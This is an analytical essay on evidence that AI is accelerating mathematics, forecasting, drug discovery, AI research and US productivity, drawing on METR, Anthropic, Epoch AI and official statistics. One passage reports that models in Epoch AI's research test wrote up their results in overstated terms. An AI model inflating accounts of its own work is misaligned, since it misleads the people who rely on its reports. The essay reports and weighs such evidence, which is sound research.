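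Reviewing doesn't speed up automatically either. Someone has to decide which of the 743 papers deserve attention, and following the whole field took twice as much reading in July as in January. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but researchers still have to judge whether the theorem is interesting.

### Storms and medicines

Hurricanes are physical events, but forecasters learn within days whether they were right, without running an experiment. They can also test a new model on records of past storms. AFP reported in November 2026 that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as accurate as two-day forecasts from earlier models. By early September, its predictions of storms' paths had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by up to 30 percent at five days, according to the meteorologist Michael Lowry.

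The benefits also arrive quickly, because emergency services already know how to use a better forecast. The centre started using AI models in 2025, so a town in a storm's path could gain from the improvement in the same season. The improvement is large, but we can't tell from one generation of models whether accuracy will keep rising faster than before or has made a one-time jump.

Drug developers have to wait much longer to find out whether they were right. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, but a better model can't shorten the time it takes to see whether patients' lungs get worse. The first patient in the drug's Phase 3 trial, the last and largest stage of testing before approval, received a dose in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

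In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) says he doesn't expect AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to speed up the discovery of cancer drugs tenfold. Knowing a protein's shape helps in designing a drug, but many of the later steps are experiments.

His formula measures progress per dollar, so it leaves out another difficulty in medicine, which is waiting time. Suppose that finding a candidate drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI made the first stage instantaneous, each new medicine would arrive after eight years instead of twelve. The number of new medicines per year could rise by far more. If companies found ten times as many good candidates and tested them all, ten times as many medicines would arrive each year, starting eight years later.

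Companies couldn't test all the extra candidates, because each trial needs patients, doctors and money, so most would wait. AI might then help more by choosing better candidates than by finding more of them. If one candidate in ten passes its trials and AI raises this to two in ten, the number of new medicines doubles without any extra patients. Drug discovery could therefore speed up years before the number of approvals rises, and we could infer little about medicine in the 2030s from a flat count of approvals in 2026.

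### What a solved problem is worth

On Thanksgiving Day 2026, an 18-year-old engineering student in France opened Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on open mathematical problems. By the following Monday it listed 2,616 as solved, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. By count, that was seven times OpenAI's October release. But many of the problems came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and mathematicians had not struggled with any of those for generations. In some cases, someone had made a mistake when translating the question into Lean, so an agent gave a valid proof of the wrong statement.

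Dates can also distort estimates of AI's effect. Thomas Bloom's website lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier and nobody had updated the list. METR tried to date each solution by the year of its paper. It found that the pace had already risen in 2024 and couldn't explain why. Starting the comparison in 2025 would make AI's effect look smaller than starting it in 2023.

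A count also treats results as separate when they depend on each other or overlap. In October, OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Another October result showed that the zeros of the zeta function, which are points connected with the prime numbers, can't lie in a large region that the Riemann hypothesis also rules out. Six weeks later, the proof of the full hypothesis made that result unnecessary for the zeta function, although the October result also covers a wider family of functions.

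Few of these theorems have an immediate use. Leech and colleagues see no practical application for the October result on prime numbers, because the algorithms it makes more reliable already have fast versions that work well enough. The new method for matrix multiplication could eventually be more useful, but *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says nobody had yet found a case where it is faster in practice. A method's exponent describes only how the number of steps grows for very large tables, and a method with a low exponent can need so many extra steps that it is slower on every table anyone wants to multiply.

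Many mathematicians object to the counts for a different reason. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, who left mathematics to found an AI company, starts from Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems. Peter Woit argues in the blog post *Slopocalypse* that researchers earn credit for solving problems as a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI exploited this by collecting as much credit as it could. In September, twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues signed their letter.

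Hard problems have often been useful because people invented new methods while failing to solve them. If an AI settles a question with a proof that nobody learns from, mathematicians get the answer but lose a reason to develop new methods. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and yet progress stalls, though he doesn't predict it. This concern can be overstated, because a theorem stays proved, and people can use it now and study it later. Other papers in the October release already built on the result about prime numbers. How often later work uses results is a better guide to their value than how many there are, but it takes years to measure, and AI can now produce the later work too.

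For other fields, Benjamin Jones suggests measuring the outcome people want, such as years of healthy life in medicine or extra output in industry, and giving it a value. By that measure, one good treatment for dementia could be worth more than thousands of number sequences, and an extra day's warning of hurricanes might be worth more than most of the autumn's theorems. The most impressive accelerations so far have been in outcomes that are easy to count and check, so they are poor evidence about the average value of AI's discoveries.

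Even correctly valued discoveries don't simply add up to economic growth. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields then hold back the economy. If productivity is rising by 1 percent a year in every sector, and research then speeds up 18-fold in the fields that serve a tenth of total spending, growth jumps to 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.7 percent a year. But with an elasticity of 0.5 between sectors, the Baumol effect halves the fast sector's share of spending within ten years, and growth falls to 1.8 percent. A threefold speedup in every field would instead give 3 percent growth in both the first year and the tenth.

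## Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI research is such a small part of the economy that doubling its productivity would barely change GDP directly. It matters because better models can help with chip design, accounting and further AI research. The case for rapid transformation depends on AI improving AI research so much that each gain leads to a larger one. A company that doubled its pace of research and then held that pace would reach the same models sooner, but growth would not become explosive.

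### Code, delegated work and staff opinion

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Its average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The first figure measures authorship, so it would be the same whether Claude's code saved an engineer an hour or a week. The second measures the amount of code, which can grow much faster than the amount of software released. Demirer and colleagues found that in public code, 17 times as many lines came with 1.3 times as many releases. An engineer who directs several agents can also produce a lot of code for experiments that fail.

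Another of the company's figures comes closer to research. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The figure comes from an index that the company proposes in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic sorted its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it, using its own models as raters. The evidence came from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

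The ratings run from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that over 90 percent of the work had reached at least level 3, and that none had reached level 5, where AI works without people.

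This index measures who does the work, not how quickly results arrive. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, projects would finish 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If supervising Claude took as long as doing the work, automating that 26 percent would save no time. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true speed-up could exceed 1.35.

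The weights add another uncertainty. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 of every 100 staff hours and now take 5 hours of supervision. Claude leads 26 percent of the work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but only 6 percent (5 of 79 hours) if they are weighted by the new ones. Anthropic has not published its task list or individual ratings, so outsiders can't check how much this matters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge work that AI produced.

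Staff estimates are much larger. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said the results of its latest trial with software developers were unreliable. More developers than before had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and their absence probably made the measured speed-up too small.

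### Giving an agent a research question

Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in October 2026. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups overstated both results. Two newer models did better, though they had already seen the method and still did not fully solve the task.

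The low scores count against the case for rapid transformation, which depends on AI regularly finding ideas as good as the one Epoch AI chose for the test. The test was hard, because that was a human idea that had worked, and most human researchers would presumably have fallen short too.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a more open-ended task. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

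The agents did all the engineering without help. Some of their first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors, but they dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours both agents had given up their most ambitious aims, and they finished with time left and more than half of the model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

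A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result. Still, two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, also have a public position to defend, as they acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The age of the models is a more serious limitation, because Anthropic has released several stronger ones since Opus 4.8.

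Claude's judgement appears to be improving in Anthropic's own tests. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step was at least as good as the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Researchers may make their worst choices at those points, which would make Claude look better by comparison. It is also easier to recognise a good next step than a project worth six days of work.

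### How fast the models improve

The best evidence on results comes from METR, whose researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for about 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5, after Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's main conclusion, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

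That estimate relies partly on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It very tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Most of the 12-fold gain that employees perceive does not show up as faster improvement in models, just as most of the gain in code did not show up in releases.

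According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The index also has no natural unit, so ten points a year is twice as fast as five only if a point near the top of the scale represents as large an advance as one lower down.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own research, as an earlier acceleration shows. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Claude still led under 1 percent of Anthropic's research almost two years later, so AI can hardly have been the main cause of that change. METR likewise thinks that other causes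 contributed a great deal to the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's part has grown since.

For growth to become explosive, the speed-up itself has to keep increasing. Published estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic rose within a few months from at least 1.5, to 1.7, and then to 1.9. METR reached the last figure partly by including models that the company had not released, so the rise reflects both a real change and better data. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR thinks the company's public report understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

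OpenAI also sped up in 2026 but gives a different explanation. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki tracks progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He uses the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. It fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 percent to about 45 percent.

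The fall steepened in 2026. OpenAI credits the steeper fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The evidence that AI is the main cause of faster progress therefore comes from one company.

Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and the later o3 have almost the same pretraining score (0.904 and 0.902), but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scores 149. The difference comes from later training, in which a model practises solving problems. The scores are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on a December 4 post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

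### Cheaper models and better methods

Models also improve by doing the same work for less money. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that was much faster than the average.

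Research explains only part of this fall, because chips have also become cheaper and companies may have cut their profit margins. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms alone raise efficiency about sixfold a year. Neither figure on its own shows that AI is speeding up research, because human researchers could produce a steady 13-fold fall in cost every year.

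Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less compute than outsiders usually assume. If better methods matter more than larger training runs, an AI that invents methods could speed up progress without waiting for new data centres. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and an AI would need it to test ideas, as human researchers do.

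### More automated researchers, or more that they can do

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli works out what kind of AI progress could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research work each chip supplies on those tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61.

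The share of research tasks that AI can do limits how much it can increase total research. With unlimited AI labour, total research would reach about 6 times what the human staff could do alone if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if it could do 90 percent. In practice AI labour is limited, so the table applies the paper's formula to different amounts of it, measured in human-researcher equivalents.

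| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the human staff | 100 times the human staff | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90 percent | 2 | 68 | 370 |

In the first column, a much more capable AI adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. In the top row, going from 100 times the staff to an unlimited number adds almost nothing, because people can't keep up with their half of the work.

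For progress to accelerate, both conditions have to improve fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Tadepalli expresses each as a return, which must exceed 1. The return on efficiency is

growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research staff,

with both rates in logarithms. In recent years the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If hiring stopped, AI labour would have to grow at least as fast to keep up the same progress, and with a fixed number of chips it grows only as fast as efficiency. The answer depends heavily on the efficiency estimate:

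| Source of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Training improvements that help models of any size | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Prices of open models, without the effect of better chips | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI's fall in cost, including better chips | 13-fold | 3.0 |

The last two returns use Tadepalli's figure for staff growth. The bottom return is too high for this purpose because the model holds the chips fixed.

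In the paper, capability has a return of 3.45, so it looks less restrictive. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. Automation at that rate is far faster than in Jones and Tonetti's historical data.

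When Tadepalli varies all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations. That share depends on ranges chosen to cover published estimates, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else.

The capability estimate may be too high because it comes from tasks with a clear definition of success. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of those tasks also grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

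In Anthropic's index, the share of research that Claude did not lead fell from about 99 to 74 percent in six months. If that share approximates the share of work AI can't do, and the rest of the formula stays the same, the return on capability is about 0.8 instead of 3.45. This is only a rough guess, because leading a task is a stricter standard than completing it half the time, and six months is a short period. But capability could limit progress as much as efficiency does.

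The agents' weakness at open-ended research is therefore important. Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress in making AI systems more efficient, since anyone can measure whether a change made a model cheaper or faster. But they doubt that these gains would produce broad, explosive progress without better judgement. In Tadepalli's terms, AI could supply more and more automated researchers, but people would still have to choose what those researchers work on.

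The model also leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. The world's stock of AI computing has doubled about every seven months, which means it has grown 3.3-fold a year. If past progress depended on that growth rather than the growth in staff, efficiency would have to rise 3.3-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the pooled estimate would fall well short.

### From theorems to training methods

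Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, he said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Pachocki, who works at OpenAI, makes a similar inference. The company had given its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After it upgraded a model whose pretraining score was about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a similar burst of results as soon as 2027, because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years.

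AI research and mathematics are partly comparable. Both need few physical materials, and computers can score both new training methods and proofs. The mathematics results also came suddenly. As late as August, METR had found only weak evidence that people were solving open mathematical problems faster. Agents' failures in tests that summer are therefore weak evidence about what models will do a year later.

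The comparison is weaker on the cost of an attempt. OpenAI's model fully solved only about one in 17 of the problems it tried, which was affordable because each attempt was cheap. If testing one new training method cost $1 million in computing, 17 attempts would cost $17 million. Small experiments are cheaper, but they may not show how much an improvement helps a larger model. One study that Tadepalli uses accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements whose benefit depends on a model's size produced a 2,700-fold gain, and all the others together produced only a 2.6-fold gain. Researchers can extrapolate from a series of small models, but they still need some large runs to check the extrapolation.

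A proof is also final, while a new training method has to keep working when researchers combine it with hundreds of others. Progress in mathematics is therefore stronger evidence for a burst of new ideas in AI research than for an equally large increase in how quickly models are finished. Patel's forecast that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030 also has to assume that skill at AI research will quickly carry over to fields such as medicine, where experiments take years.

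### Three forecasts and what they need

On November 10, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. Its forecasters who worked on the update all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

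Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. But doubling the pace would produce an AI that could replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027 only if such an AI was already close. The forecast was made nearly 14 months before that date. At twice the old pace, a company would make about 2.3 years' worth of progress in that time, or about 2.6 years' worth if the pace doubled again after a year. So the forecast requires that, at the pace of 2024 and 2025, people would have needed less than three more years to build such an AI.

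Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, in which research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. That seems possible but hard to reconcile with the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced in the summer. Judgement would have to improve as suddenly as mathematical ability did. An index that counts tasks AI leads under supervision could also come close to 100 percent while people still chose the projects.

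Ege Erdil, who also argues that AI will automate most ordinary work before research, gave a longer timeline in a debate that Patel published on November 27. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but full automation is a more demanding outcome than AI that replaces the best AI researchers. Erdil gives a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is a closer comparison.

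To forecast 2040, Erdil has to assume that the acceleration in AI research soon levels off. If research kept up twice its old pace, it would make 26 years' worth of progress in 13 years, but if its pace doubled every year, it would make over 16,000 years' worth. The acceleration could level off because compute for experiments is short, or because neither benchmarks nor proofs provide good training for some tasks. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the evidence on the point where these forecasts differ most.

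## What the national statistics show and miss

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest pace in three years. Incomes, which statisticians add up separately as a check, grew at 4.4 percent, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Employment had almost stopped growing. Hours worked rose at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the quarter, and HRD America reported in December that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, with unemployment at 4.0 percent.

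We would expect fast growth with hardly any extra workers if machines were taking over a lot of work. But a construction boom, heavy consumer spending and cautious employers would produce the same figures.

### Why one quarter is weak evidence

Statisticians keep revising both output and hours worked, the two numbers used to calculate productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculated the 2.1 percent before the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, so the productivity figure will probably rise by two or three tenths of a point. BLS had also just raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent at an annual rate. Corrections of this size can hide AI's effect. A San Francisco Fed analysis, described in Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, puts AI's contribution to productivity growth so far at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage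 points. Even if AI added 0.5 points every year, it would raise output per hour by only about 0.12 percent in a quarter, less than the second-quarter correction of about 0.17 percent.

Quarterly productivity growth also varies widely. BLS (2026) reported growth of 5.2 percent for the third quarter of 2025, but over the following four quarters productivity rose by only 2.1 percent. A single quarter is therefore poor evidence that AI has succeeded or failed. For example, if AI raised output per hour by 0.1 percent while a bad winter lowered it by 0.3 percent, the statistics would show a fall.

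Even a full year of productivity data can be hard to interpret. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that a liftoff had begun. The Economist estimated 2025 growth at about 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average, in an article reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. BLS now puts growth at 2.3 percent for 2025 and 3.2 percent for 2024, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Productivity growth therefore slowed while many more people began using AI at work. AI may still have helped if something else that had raised productivity in 2024 faded, but AI can't have been the main influence on the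 yearly changes.

Productivity can rise because output grows or because people work fewer hours. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that falling hours drove the rise in productivity from 2022 to 2025, as they did in the recession year of 2009, while rapid output growth drove the boom of the 1990s. In the latest year, output grew by 2.3 percent and hours by 0.2 percent, which fits neither pattern well. It isn't unusual for output to grow much faster than employment. By The Economist's count, the gap has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

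### How imported chips cancel out

Building an AI data centre counts towards GDP as investment, even if nobody ever uses the centre. Once it is running, it raises GDP further only if people pay for its services or use them to produce more.

Building data centres can add less to GDP than companies spend on them, because GDP excludes imports. Suppose a company pays $100 million for a data centre, of which $60 million buys imported chips and servers and $40 million pays American builders and suppliers. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. If the chips spend three months in a warehouse first, they count as inventories instead of investment, and subtracting imports still cancels them out.

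The contributions to third-quarter GDP growth, reported in Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), show the same cancellation on a large scale.

| Part of GDP | Contribution to growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 2.78 |
| Fixed investment, including equipment, software and buildings | 2.10 |
| Change in inventories | 1.64 |
| Government | 0.97 |
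| Exports minus imports | −3.21 |
| Total | 4.28 |

Freedom Bunker attributes 87 percent of growth (3.74 of 4.28 percentage points) to investment and inventories. By the same method, consumers account for 65 percent and government for 23 percent. These shares add up to 175 percent because the method leaves out imports.

Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) makes the opposite mistake. It reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off third-quarter US growth, and concludes that AI is holding the economy back. But the subtraction only removes equipment already counted in investment or inventories, so GDP would be about the same without those purchases.

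Estimates of AI's share of US growth in 2025 ranged from zero to 92 percent, largely because economists treated imports differently, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). Goldman Sachs put the contribution of AI investment at "basically zero". Capital Economics estimated 0.3 percentage points, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) found a positive contribution that varied widely from quarter to quarter. Its measure includes all software and computers, even those unrelated to AI, so it probably overstates AI's contribution. A few tenths of a percentage point seems most plausible.

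Spending on data centres adds to GDP growth only while it keeps rising. If companies spent $1 trillion on data centres every year, GDP would stay higher than it would be without them, but the spending would add nothing to growth. Capital Economics estimates that a 10 percent annual drop in AI spending would take about 0.1 percentage points off GDP growth.

### What the Federal Reserve's economists found

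*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by four Federal Reserve staff members, is the fullest official survey of AI's effects. It appeared on November 12, but they completed most of the analysis in June, before the year's most capable models came out. The detailed figures below come from a summary of the paper on the Chinese financial site JRJ.

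AI's effect is clearest in investment. Companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. In a middle scenario based on projects announced by May 2026, data-centre investment reaches an annual rate of over $880 billion by the end of 2027, or more than 2 percent of GDP. About half the money goes to imports. Some of these plans may be delayed, because the wait for certain gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five, and some local governments have restricted data centres that need too much power or water.

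Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with about double that forecast for 2026. In their model, such an increase corresponds to a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This spending is evidence of what the firms expect from AI, but they may be wrong, and even if they are right, the AI sector is only part of the economy.

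So far AI has made some things more expensive. Data centres compete with other buyers for memory chips, storage and circuit boards. Prices in a category of consumer goods that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose by nearly 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3 percent a year for three years. Carollo and colleagues find a noticeable but limited effect on overall inflation. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, expects AI to ease inflation eventually by raising what the economy can produce "substantially but gradually", according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI's Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*.

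Carollo and colleagues find small and mixed effects on jobs, mainly among people starting their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Only about one worker in ten uses AI at work every day. Firms also use it relatively little in research and development, where people who expect rapid transformation think it will matter most.

The paper finds that AI has had a small effect on total productivity growth, and that the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. It still argues that AI will probably have large and lasting effects. Data published since June give no reason to revise the paper's estimate of the effect so far. Productivity rose by 2.2 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (BLS, *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026*, 2026) and by about the same in the year to the third.

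### Beyond the technology sector

If AI were raising productivity widely, industries where people can use it for much of their work should be pulling ahead of the others. Soto and colleagues compared three groups of industries with different levels of exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, than in the least exposed, which includes construction and hotels. But the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady, so the gap may have little to do with AI.

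Much of the recent improvement comes from the technology sector. Software-producing industries make up about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy but supplied more than 40 percent of the acceleration in TFP growth after 2017, according to *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026). Relative to their size, these industries contributed about ten times as much as the rest of the economy. The acceleration began years before ChatGPT, so ordinary software must explain part of it.

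Managers report somewhat larger gains than the national statistics show. In a survey by Federal Reserve economists, summarised in Patria.cz's *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*, companies reported productivity gains in many industries, the largest being more than 2 percent in finance and highly skilled services. If industries that account for a fifth of the economy gained 2 percent, national productivity would rise by 0.4 percent. This would be a real gain outside the technology sector, but too small to detect in the national totals. Managers may also overestimate the gains, and in the international survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of managers reported no effect.

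Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity nationally, although companies reported gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*).

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists infer its effect from differences between industries. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, found that AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. The results were less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread. The evidence for gains outside technology is therefore suggestive, and no study has found large ones.

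### Young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They compared 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI with older workers in the same occupations and with people in less exposed ones. In the version that Carollo and colleagues cite, they found a relative fall of 16 percent in young workers' employment. The gap was 19 percent in the August 2026 update.

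The 16 percent fall is relative to a comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 16 percent of these young people lost their jobs. If their employment fell by 6 percent while the comparison group's grew by 12 percent, the ratio would be 0.94/1.12 = 0.84. Carollo and colleagues also attribute the effect mainly to less hiring, not to layoffs.

Highfill and Samuels found the opposite pattern across industries, where AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. Both results could be true, since a bank might hire fewer junior programmers, whose work AI can do, and more young people in its branches. The Stanford comparison would show the first change, while a comparison of industries would show the combined effect of both. But Highfill and Samuels' results depend on when they assume AI became widespread, and other events after 2022 may have hurt young programmers in particular.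 Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, describes the evidence as inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups as premature.

### What GDP leaves out

Someone who used to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return might now pay $20 for an AI program that does it equally well. If statisticians treat the $280 drop in spending as a fall in the price of tax returns, real output stays the same, and GDP rises once the accountant finds other work. But statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, as Soto and colleagues note. If they see the lower revenue and miss the lower price, they will record fewer tax returns. If the program is free, they will have no spending to record.

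Improvements in quality cause a similar problem. Software prices have risen lately, and Carollo and colleagues think new AI features may be part of the reason. If a program costs 8 percent more and is 8 percent more useful, output has risen and inflation is zero. But if statisticians miss the new features, they will record 8 percent inflation and no extra output. The choice of price index can matter a great deal even within one quarter. According to Freedom Bunker, about a third of the upward revision to third-quarter GDP came from a lower estimate of inflation.

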